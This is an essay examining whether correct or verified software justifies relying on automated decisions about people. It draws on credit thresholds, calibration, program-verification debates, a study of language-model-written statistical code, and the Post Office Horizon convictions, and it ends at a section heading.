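# Well-engineered software and reliance on AI decisions in credit, health and policing

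## What exactly is trusted when a machine decides about a person?

Banks, hospitals and police forces use software to help them make decisions about people. A lender's program estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, a hospital's estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, and a police program compares a face caught on camera with stored photographs. Each program gives the person a numerical score, and a loan, a biopsy or an arrest may depend on it. Staff rely on the score when they act on it without checking it independently. The system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance for a stated purpose, whether or not anyone relies on it.

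One tempting line of thought runs from the quality of the software to the quality of the decisions:

1. The software is well made.
2. Well-made software does what it is specified to do.
3. So its decisions deserve reliance.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. A specification is the written statement of what a program should do, and a bank can write a bad one. If the specification tells the program to decline everyone who has moved house in the past year, a flawless program will decline them all, including a nurse who moved to be nearer her hospital and has never missed a payment. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that following the specification produces decisions that are right often enough, for these people and this use. Reading the code cannot establish that premise, because it is a claim about borrowers, patients or suspects.

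Engineers distinguish verification, which means showing that a program meets its specification, from validation, which means showing that a system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. Verification has limits, even when it takes the form of a mathematical proof. But even if verification succeeds completely, the argument above still goes from verification to reliance without validation.

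Well-made software could reasonably be defined as including a sensible specification, but then nobody could know that software is well made until they had studied how its decisions turn out, and the quality of the code would no longer be the reason to trust those decisions. Good code is probably some evidence that the rest of the system is sound, since careful engineers tend to be careful about everything. That evidence is weak, though, because the people who wrote the code may not be the people who chose the data or decided what the program should predict.

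Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, list four steps at which trust in an analysis can break down. Analysts turn a real-world goal into a goal for a particular set of data, turn that into a mathematical problem, pick an algorithm to solve it, and run the algorithm as code. Only the last step is programming. One of their examples is a study of microcredit (small loans in developing countries) that pooled seven randomised trials from seven countries. Somebody had to decide whether goats in rural Mexico count as consumption or investment. Somebody also chose to report the average effect, which can be positive even if only a few borrowers gain and some are harmed. The team had good reason to trust Stan, the well-tested statistical language in which they fitted the model, but Stan's reliability is not evidence that the goats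 were classified correctly.

Their other example is a problem that actually occurred, in a forecast of the 2020 American presidential election. The team again trusted Stan's computation, but some of their assumptions about how the states' results move together were flawed. They noticed some of these errors only after publishing the forecast, and had to rebuild the model and explain the changes in public.

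### From an application to a refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and consider what has to happen before the bank turns her down.

The bank first needs data about her income, debts and payment history. Code fetches and stores the data, but people chose which facts to ask for. The bank also needs a recorded outcome from past borrowers for the model to predict, such as falling three months behind within two years of borrowing. Somebody chose those time periods. A learning program then uses code and mathematics to fit a model, a formula that links the data to the outcome, within a design that people selected. The formula turns the woman's details into a score, say a 12% chance of default, and this step is pure computation. The bank has set a threshold, the score above which the decision changes from lending to declining. If the threshold is 10%, she is over it. The bank's policy might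 then be to refuse her, charge her more or pass her file to a loan officer. A manager wrote that policy, even if software carries it out.

A diagnosis and a face match have the same links.

| Link | Loan | Diagnosis | Face match | Code or human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Income, debts, payment history | Symptoms, test results, scans | Camera image and the stored photographs | People choose what to collect; code handles it |
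| Recorded outcome | Default within two years | Diagnosis in the patient's file | Pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people" | Human choice |
| Model | Formula linking details to default | Formula linking findings to disease | Network that turns each face into numbers | Code, within a design people chose |
| Score | Estimated probability of default | Estimated probability of disease | Similarity of two faces | Code |
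| Threshold | Score above which the bank declines | Score above which the clinic investigates | Similarity above which the system reports a match | Human choice |
| Action | Refusal | Further tests or treatment | Questioning, search or arrest | Human choice, even if software carries it out |

The face match differs in that its score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person.

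Good code does not fix problems that arise earlier, such as gaps in the data. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician Spiegelhalter (2018) describes a "heart age" calculator that his team had adapted from an existing model and that 2.9 million people used in three days. Users were annoyed that it took no account of exercise. The model was based on 2.3 million people's records from general practitioners' databases, which had no question about physical fitness, so even a perfect implementation of the formula would have left exercise out.

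The recorded outcome can mislead in a less visible way when it is a proxy target, which a model predicts in place of the thing of interest. For example, a model may predict cost in place of illness, or arrest in place of crime. It then learns whatever leads to the recorded cost or arrest, whether or not that has anything to do with illness or crime.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding information to a model can make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Assume also that where people live has little effect on whether they offend, but a considerable effect on whether the police catch them. The person under heavier policing has then probably committed fewer offences, because each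 one was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but will wrongly suggest that he is more likely to commit another crime. An engineer who tested the model with and without the neighbourhood against arrest records would therefore choose the version that is worse at predicting crime. How often this happens in practice is hard to say, because it depends on how neighbourhood relates to actual offending, which nobody observes directly.

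### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold looks like the most technical link in the chain and is in fact the one with the plainest value judgement in it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard derivation. Let p be the probability that the applicant defaults. Declining her is a mistake if she would have repaid, a false positive, and costs c_FP. Lending to her is a mistake if she defaults, a false negative, and costs c_FN. The expected cost of declining is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of lending is p × c_FN. The lender does better to decline whenever lending has the higher expected cost, which rearranges to:

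p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If declining a good borrower costs 1 and lending to a defaulter costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The woman with a 12% chance of default gets no loan, although she would probably repay. This is rational, and Elkan gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In a well-known set of German credit data, the two costs are 1 and 5, so the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a manual for a machine-learning package, sets the threshold at 17%.

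The 1 and the 9 stand for the lender's own losses, in interest and principal, which it can estimate from its accounts. But D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the two errors in lending fall on different parties: a default mostly hurts the lender, and a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. If the bank decided, or a regulator required it, to count the applicant's loss as well, and put the loss from a wrongful refusal at 3, the threshold would become 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. The woman would then get her loan, although the data, the model, the score and the code would be unchanged. Someone has to decide whose losses to count before the threshold can be calculated, and that choice can't be settled by mathematics.

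The same applies to harms that aren't financial, such as a missed tumour against a needless biopsy, or a suspect who goes free against an innocent person under arrest. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) works through an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at 80%. An organisation that doesn't specify how bad each error is still makes a judgement, because standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

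All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, which means that among all the people who score s, a share s turn out to have the condition. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s, where Y = 1 stands for having the condition. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate calibration with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. On 15 occasions the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because calibration can only be measured over many cases. Similarly, if the applicants a lender scores at 8% in fact default 12% of the time, it will lend to people it should decline, given its own costs. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) shows that if the score is calibrated and is the only information the decision-maker has, the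 cost-based threshold is the best possible rule.

But a score can be well calibrated without being useful. About 39% of the *Titanic* passengers in Spiegelhalter's data survived. A rule that gives every passenger a 39% chance of survival is well calibrated over the whole ship but doesn't distinguish between passengers. On test cases, that rule was right 64% of the time, compared with 81% for a simple decision tree.

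### Counting the errors

The other basic measures come from counting people. The invented figures below describe 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of whom would default, and a model that flags 250 of the applicants for refusal.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and declined | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged and approved | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

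Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 70 of 100 defaulters, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, here 180 of 900 good borrowers, or 20%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 70 of 250, or 28%, so most of the people this bank refuses would have repaid.

An accuracy figure such as 90% is very little help in deciding whether to use a system. The model gets 790 of the 1,000 cases right, while a bank that lent to everybody would get 900 right. But if refusing a good borrower costs 1 and lending to a defaulter costs 9, the model's errors cost 450 (180 good borrowers refused and 30 defaulters accepted), while lending to everybody costs 900 (100 defaulters accepted).

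Positive predictive value also changes with the population. Suppose a lender moves the model to a town where only 10 applicants in 1,000 would default, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. It now flags 7 defaulters and 198 good borrowers, so its positive predictive value drops from 28% to about 3%, even though the code hasn't changed. This is one reason validation has to refer to a particular setting.

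The table also contains numbers that no real bank would have. Selective labels are outcomes known only for people who received a certain decision, such as repayment by approved borrowers. Here the bank would see that 30 approved borrowers defaulted and 720 repaid, but it would never learn that, of the 250 people it declined, 70 would have defaulted and 180 would have repaid.

All three measures need at least one of those missing numbers, so the bank can't calculate any of them from its own loan book. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company that wanted to improve on its loan officers' decisions. When the model rejected someone the officers had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid, but when it approved someone they had refused, there was no loan to check. Research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*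 (2025) found that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Bail and child protection decisions raise the same difficulty. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child protection, some outcomes are recorded only for families that the authorities chose to investigate.

### Claims about a system and claims by it

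In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter (2020) distinguishes claims made about an algorithm from claims made by it. Claims about an algorithm usually come from its developer or seller, for example that it is accurate, has been tested or will reduce losses. Claims by the algorithm are its outputs, such as that an applicant has a 12% chance of default. Each kind needs its own evidence. "The code meets its specification" is a claim about the system, and it may well be true even if the 12% is wrong. Spiegelhalter proposes gathering the evidence in phases, as in drug trials.

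The claim that a program does good can be true even when many of the program's own claims are false. In his 2018 lecture Spiegelhalter describes a trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which involved 40 junior doctors and more than 5,000 patients over 29 months. The program was right 64% of the time overall and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis, and it very rarely corrected a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter's explanation is that the forms and the computer pushed junior doctors to commit themselves to a diagnosis. So introducing the program did some good, but a doctor who relied on its diagnoses of appendicitis would have been wrong more often than right.

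The philosopher O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, which means judging trustworthiness first. She calls simply having more trust "a stupid aim". The clients of Bernard Madoff trusted him, and he defrauded them. Hospitals and banks therefore shouldn't just try to get people to trust their systems more. O'Neill also thinks the sensible reply to "Do you trust them?" is "To do what?", since she might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, it might be reasonable to rely on a credit model that ranks applicants well to decide whose file a loan officer reads first, but not to refuse anyone outright.

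O'Neill says we should ask whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Competence and reliability carry over to software fairly well, since we can test how often a program is right and whether it stays that way, but honesty does not. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, deal with this by distinguishing reliance on a technology from trust in its supplier. A bank that buys a credit model, for example, relies on the scores and trusts the seller to have told the truth about how they were tested and on whom. O'Neill advises anyone who wants such trust to provide usable evidence that they deserve it, and for a seller of credit models that has to include evidence about borrowers.

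## What does correct code guarantee?

A supplier can use testing or proof to support the claim that its program meets its specification. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. A proof covers every input that the specification allows. Most suppliers of business software prove nothing about their code, and many medical device makers follow a process standard such as IEC 62304. But proof is the strongest evidence that code is correct, so it gives the best test of what correct code guarantees.

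### A proved lending program

A proof that a program is correct shows that whenever a precondition holds before the program runs, and the program finishes, a postcondition holds afterwards.

Consider a lender that wants to decline exactly those applicants whose estimated probability of default exceeds 10%. Its model adds up risk points for debts, income and payment history, and converts the total n, a whole number, into a probability p:

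p = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/10,000))

The woman in the previous section, with her 12% chance of default, has about −19,924 points. To save time, the program doesn't calculate p at all but compares n with a fixed number:

- Precondition: n is a whole number.
- Program: if n ≥ −21,972, decline; otherwise, approve.
- Postcondition: the decision is "decline" if and only if p > 0.10.

The probability p exceeds 0.10 exactly when 1 + e^(−n/10,000) < 10. This is equivalent to e^(−n/10,000) < 9, and so to n > −10,000 × ln 9, which is about −21,972.25. Since n is a whole number, this is the same as n ≥ −21,972, the condition that the program checks. The program therefore declines exactly the people it should, whatever n is.

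Suppose the programmer types > instead of ≥. The program is then wrong for only one total, −21,972, where it approves the loan although p is just over 10%. A tester who picks 1,000 totals at random from the 60,000 or so between −50,000 and 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of picking that one. A good tester would try the numbers on either side of the boundary and find the mistake, but in a long program the boundaries are harder to see. Anyone who attempted the proof would find the mistake, because the last step would fail.

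Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, show how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impractical. Each yes-or-no condition in a program can send it one of two ways, so a 1,000-line program with a condition every ten lines has 2^100 possible paths, or about 10^30. Trying each path once, at a billion tests a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Some paths can never occur because the conditions depend on each other, but a large program usually still has far too many to test. Testing a sample of paths is less informative than testing a thermometer at a sample of temperatures, since nobody can be sure that software errors follow a statistical pattern. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 22 degrees is almost certainly accurate at 21, but a program may handle two neighbouring inputs with entirely different lines of code.

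Proof is also limited. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, so no single method can verify every program against every specification. People can still prove a particular program correct, as with the lending program. Symons and Horner accept that probably no practising verifier is looking for a fully general method.

Suppose the lender uses the proved program, but the staff who prepared the past records for the model marked a borrower as having defaulted if he had ever made a late payment. Of 1,000 applicants with the same total as the woman, 120 will pay late at some point, so the model's 12% is accurate as a prediction of late payment. But 90 of those 120 will be a few days late once or twice and then repay in full. Only the other 30, or 3% of the 1,000, will cost the lender any money, far below the 10% at which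 it wants to refuse applicants.

The program declines all 1,000 applicants, and the proof is still valid. In the postcondition, p is only the number the formula produces, so the proof would work equally well if p were the probability that the applicant owns a dog. The lender has to check what "default" meant in the records, because checking the code again would not help.

### Program, model and world

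Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, makes this point about computer systems in general. He wrote for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, at a time when American planners were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles. His argument has these steps:

1. People who design a system start from a model of the part of the world it will deal with, and a model always leaves things out. The model behind a drug-dosing system might include a patient's weight but not her taste in music.
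2. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree. It covers nothing outside the model.
4. In particular, no proof covers the relation between the model and the world.
5. The system nevertheless acts in the world. The drug goes into a real patient.
6. So a proved program can do something that nobody intended, wherever the world differs from the model in a way that matters.

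Smith's main example is the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland. On 5 October 1960 it reported a large group of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. It had detected its own radar signals reflected from the moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. The officers who met to assess the threat decided against a counter-attack, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody had proved the warning software correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because there is no reason to expect that designers who didn't think of the moon when they wrote the program would have thought of it when they wrote the specification.

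Even a simple specification can fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program for factoring a number C, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. This answer is useless, but a proof would confirm that it meets the specification. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith thinks trying to construct a proof is still worthwhile, because it forces people to be explicit about what they want and often exposes mistakes. But he objects to the word "correctness" and would prefer "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two descriptions are compatible.

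Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith goes too far. Leaving details out of a description needn't distort it. A true statement that a jacket is red stays true whether or not it mentions the jacket's size. And some programs deal only with mathematics. For example, the requirement for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers can be stated exactly, and once the program is proved to meet it, only the hardware can go wrong.

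Ladkin seems right about such programs, and Smith also treats mathematics as a special case. But Ladkin accepts that for drug dosing and missile warning, it may be impossible to show precisely that the requirements match what users want. Lending, diagnosis and policing are like drug dosing in this respect, because their requirements are about people.

### The argument over program verification

Smith's paper belongs to a long quarrel among computer scientists about what proofs of programs are good for. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, rework it, use the result and sometimes find mistakes, not just because somebody has written a proof down. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough for any map) stood for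 eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Nobody would read the proof of a payroll program that carefully, because it would be extremely long and dull.

De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He would know that his program met its specification, but not how safe or dependable it was, or what would happen if someone used it outside its working limits.

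They also thought, wrongly, that nobody would ever verify a system large enough to do a real-world job. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with nearly 9,000 lines of C code. (A kernel is the core program that controls what all the others may do.) Another team has since built CakeML, a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. In both cases a program checks every step of the proof, but people still have to read the specification and the assumptions. For seL4 in 2009, the assumptions included that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

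Two other arguments by De Millo and colleagues have lasted better. First, people start with an informal idea of what they want, and the step from that idea to a formal specification can't be formal. Second, comparing a program with a specification is a good check only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when the two disagree, programmers change one with the other in mind, so a misunderstanding can easily end up in both. Long specifications make this worse, and real ones can be very long. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

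The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He disputed a claim by Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. As Barwise (1989) explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer thought that we can prove things with certainty about algorithms because they are abstract, but that a running program depends on a physical machine, whose behavior we know only from experience. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

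In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since he cited no one who had claimed an absolute guarantee, and many technical papers set out the limits of proof carefully. Fetzer replied that Hoare held the position he was attacking. He had a point about Hoare's words, but that doesn't show that most people who verified programs for a living believed them.

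Barwise's own view is more useful for deciding when to rely on a system. He warns against confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, but adds that this gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. Reliance should therefore depend on how good the evidence is that the model fits. For models of computers, that evidence is usually very good, because people designed the machines and understand how they work. If a lender's program has been proved correct but is refusing good customers, the lender should suspect its model of borrowers first, and the chip only after ruling out other causes.

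The safety engineer Nancy Leveson was one of the ten who signed the reply to Fetzer. Three decades later, in passages that the blogger egdaylight quotes from her column *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020), she attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, and notes that formal verification can only show that two formal models are consistent. Hoare had reached a similar view by 1996, when he said that problems and failures had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. Jackson, Millett and Thomas, who edited a National Academies report that Leveson had criticised, complained that she had misattributed a view to them, and she admitted the mistake. But they agreed with her main arguments and said that their report had made them too, so little dispute remains on this point.

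Leveson's "virtually all" probably doesn't apply to ordinary business software, though. She studies safety-critical systems such as aircraft, where people check code with unusual care, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are in the requirements. Software that gets less scrutiny can do great harm through simple coding errors, as the Post Office's Horizon system did.

### When the rules define the right answer

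The best case for relying on verified software is one where the specification itself determines what the right decision is. In *When logic lays down the law*, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) propose using formally verified software wherever computers apply the law automatically. They take their example from a European Union regulation that sets driving and rest times for lorry and bus drivers. A device in the cab called a tachograph records what the driver does, and software checks the record against the rules. If a bug leads to a fine for a driver who kept to the rules, the fine is wrong by the law's own standard, and a proof could have prevented it. The researchers grant that proof-checking programs can themselves contain errors, but think this risk is much smaller. (They also disclose that their project receives funding from a company that develops legal software for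 road transport.)

But much of the paper is about defects in the regulation. For example, a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after it. The text gives no earliest date, so on a literal reading, extra rest taken three years beforehand would count. A program proved to follow the text would accept it. Jespersen and colleagues object that where the text is unclear, the programmers end up deciding what the law is.

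They also show that two weeks arbitrarily far apart can together make a schedule illegal, even if removing either week would make it legal. Yet drivers' records may be erased after a year, and no program, however well verified, can apply such a rule correctly when the record of one of those weeks is gone. Legislators could repair both defects by rewriting the text. Lenders can't do the same for default, because nobody can write a rule that determines which applicants will repay.

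### When the behaviour is learned from data

The lending formula has few enough numbers for a person to inspect. A neural network is a formula with thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The code that runs the network may be easy to verify, since most of it multiplies and adds, but what the network does depends mostly on the weights. Two hospitals could run the same verified code with different weights, and one might miss far more tumours than the other.

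Researchers can prove some properties of a trained network. The best-known is stability under small changes to the input. For a given scan x₀ and noise level ε, this means that the network assigns the same class to x₀ and to every scan that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

Here is how such a proof works for a toy network that looks at just two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 and 1. It calculates

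h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

s = h₁ − h₂

and flags the scan if s is greater than 0.5. For a scan with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, h₁ is 1.3 and h₂ is 0, so s is 1.3 and the network flags it. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. So 2a − b is at least 1.0, while b − a is always negative, which keeps h₂ at 0. It follows that s is at least 1.0 and that the network flags every scan in this range. There are infinitely many of them, so no amount of testing could have established this. With noise of up to 0.3 the guarantee fails: if a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, s is only 0.3, and the network doesn't flag the scan.

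Large networks are much harder to verify. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. An exact method can split each "max" into two cases, one where it gives 0 and one where it doesn't, but a network with n of them may have 2^n combinations to check. The same exponential growth makes it impossible to test every path through a program.

Even a successful proof of stability doesn't show that a network is accurate. A network that labels every scan healthy is perfectly stable, but it misses every tumour. If a network has misclassified the original scan, a proof of stability shows that it gives the same wrong answer for all nearby scans. Similarly, a lender might want to prove that a rise in income, with everything else unchanged, never increases an applicant's estimated chance of default. Such a proof would be useful, but many formulas have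 this property and still estimate default badly.

To prove that a network diagnoses correctly, somebody would first have to write the postcondition. The obvious one is that, for every scan, the network outputs "cancer" if and only if the patient has cancer. No program that gets only the scan could meet this specification, because two patients can have identical scans even though one has cancer and the other has a harmless scar, and any function of the scan gives both the same answer.

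The developer can't replace "the patient has cancer" with a precise description of what cancer looks like, because nobody can write one, which is why people train networks for this job. The developer could instead use "a panel of radiologists labelled this scan as cancer", but can check that only for scans the panel has seen. This check is a test rather than a proof, and whether its result holds for the next patient depends on how closely she resembles the patients in the test.

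A specification could also require the scores to be calibrated. This avoids the problem of identical cases, because it doesn't require the right answer for each person. But nobody can prove calibration from the code and the weights, because it depends on what happens to the borrowers or patients.

### Code and proofs written by AI

Language models can now write both programs and formal proofs. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, no matter who or what wrote the proof, so these models could make verified software much cheaper. But if a model also writes the specification, a person still has to read it and decide whether it describes what they wanted. A proof checker can't make that judgment, and would accept Smith's program that factors 14 into 1 and 14.

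Much AI-written code comes with no proof, and users may trust it because it runs. *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that trust is justified for a common kind of statistical analysis that estimates how much one thing, such as a new policy, has changed another. The researchers gave seven language models 100 synthetic datasets, each with a research question, and had them write the analysis code. They counted a model's estimate as correct if it was within 50% of a reference estimate, which they had already calculated for each dataset by a standard method.

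The code ran without error in 426 cases. In 40 of these (9.4%) the estimate was wrong, and in another 26 (6.1%) the researchers could find no usable estimate in the output, so 15.5% of the analyses that ran were failures. These figures count an estimate as wrong only if its error was more than 50%, which is a generous limit. With a limit of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

The failure rate varied widely between models, however. One model, Kimi, failed in 35 of the 45 cases where its code ran, accounting for more than half of the 66 failures. Without Kimi, the failure rate would be about 8%. When Claude Sonnet's code ran, its estimate was correct 98% of the time. Models whose code ran more often also tended to get more estimates right, so code that runs without error is some evidence that a model is good, but much weaker evidence that a particular analysis is correct. The models tested included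 some as old as GPT-4o, and newer ones may well do better.

Agreement between models isn't a safe check either. On one task in an early version of the study, all nine models then under test wrote code that ran, but models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate of 5.075. The reference value was 1.428. An analyst who compared those two answers would probably have felt reassured.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how many of the failures come from choosing the wrong analysis. They matched 23 real research designs with synthetic datasets, and had nine models commit to a method before seeing any data and then write the code for it. The models got both the estimate and its margin of uncertainty right in 15.0% of cases. When the researchers gave them the reference design instead, they got both right in 51.5%. Some of that gain may have come from other details that the reference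 design specified, such as the units and how to calculate the uncertainty. Even with these details specified, the models failed in 48.5% of cases.

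## What happens when the code is wrong but presumed right?

Between 2000 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 700 people who ran post office branches, after an accounting program called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Horizon kept each branch's books, and sometimes the books were wrong. It was not AI, since it did not learn from data or make predictions about people.

Almost every long program contains mistakes, but many are still worth relying on because their mistakes are rare, harmless or easy to notice. Horizon's mistakes could send someone to prison, and the person at the counter often couldn't see them.

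### How a bug became evidence of theft

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. The Post Office introduced Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in 1999. Staff entered every sale, payment and cash delivery, and the program calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the staff then counted less, the branch had a shortfall:

shortfall = cash that Horizon calculated − cash that staff counted

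A shortfall looks the same whether a thief has taken cash from the branch or a bug has increased the amount the software records as due to be there. The Post Office generally demanded that subpostmasters pay the shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, or for false accounting if they had signed off accounts that they knew didn't match the cash.

In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser, ruling on a claim by about 550 subpostmasters, found that the Post Office's Horizon system had contained many bugs that could cause false shortfalls. Some bugs duplicated transactions. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a user pressed Enter several times on a screen that had failed to close, and Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Other bugs lost transactions because one counter stopped copying its records to another. In one version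 of Horizon, cancelling at a particular point while closing the accounts removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but not from the central records. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

Horizon handled the great majority of transactions correctly, but that is weak evidence that a particular shortfall was theft. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports an average of six convictions a year before Horizon. Suppose six people a year steal, and 10,000 branches each balance their accounts twelve times a year. If Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall in only one of every 10,000 balances, it is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. Two-thirds of the 18 people with large shortfalls would then be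 innocent. The error rate is hypothetical, but the same effect cut the lender's positive predictive value to 3% in a town with few defaulters.

More than 700 convictions in fifteen years is over 45 a year, up from six. A faulty program would produce such a rise, so it called for an investigation of Horizon, even though the Post Office could also have taken it to mean that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed.

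### Why defendants couldn't show the faults

A subpostmaster could see her own screen and printouts, but Fujitsu had the error logs and the full transaction records, and the Post Office decided what to ask for and what to hand over. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the public inquiry heard evidence that the Post Office knew of bugs that no operator would have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

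Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for Horizon data. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a document about the bug that made discrepancies disappear from the branch's screen, but the defence never got it. That bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it probably didn't cause her shortfall. But the document would have shown the jury that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the operator seeing any sign of it. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021.

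Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by a special Act in 2024. Counts of convictions that include cases brought by other prosecutors exceed 900. The government's benefits department alone prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that reviews of those cases were running late. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that the Post Office spent more than £100 million in the civil litigation trying to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was at fault. A defendant on her own, without the lawyers and computer expert those subpostmasters had, stood little chance of proving it.

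### From proof to presumption

The law once put the burden on the prosecution. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible in England and Wales unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

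The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main causes of error, because most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by someone entering wrong data. It also thought that certifying complex systems was becoming impractical, and that a party who had only received a printout often couldn't know how someone else's computer had been working. The repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

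The Post Office had supported the change. Its criminal lawyers told the Law Commission that the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented former subpostmasters, calls the Law Commission's reasoning a "colossal" error. Horizon is a counterexample to the idea that software faults are usually visible or caused by the operator. James Christie, an IT consultant, goes further and says that the Commission misrepresented the experts it relied on. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes Christie's submission as important to the government's review of the rule. Stephen Mason, a retired barrister, has long objected that judges took a presumption meant for mechanical devices, such as watches and speedometers, and applied it to software without evidence that software behaves the same way.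 He seems right about software, though not necessarily about legal history, because a few correct results are much weaker evidence that a program works than that a thermometer works.

Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters, though. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords let a store detective prove that the tills were working properly, because she knew how they operated and had seen no sign of trouble. The Post Office could probably have found an employee to say the same about Horizon. The larger obstacle was getting access to the computer system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and is unlikely to have it without that access.

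### The review that began in 2025

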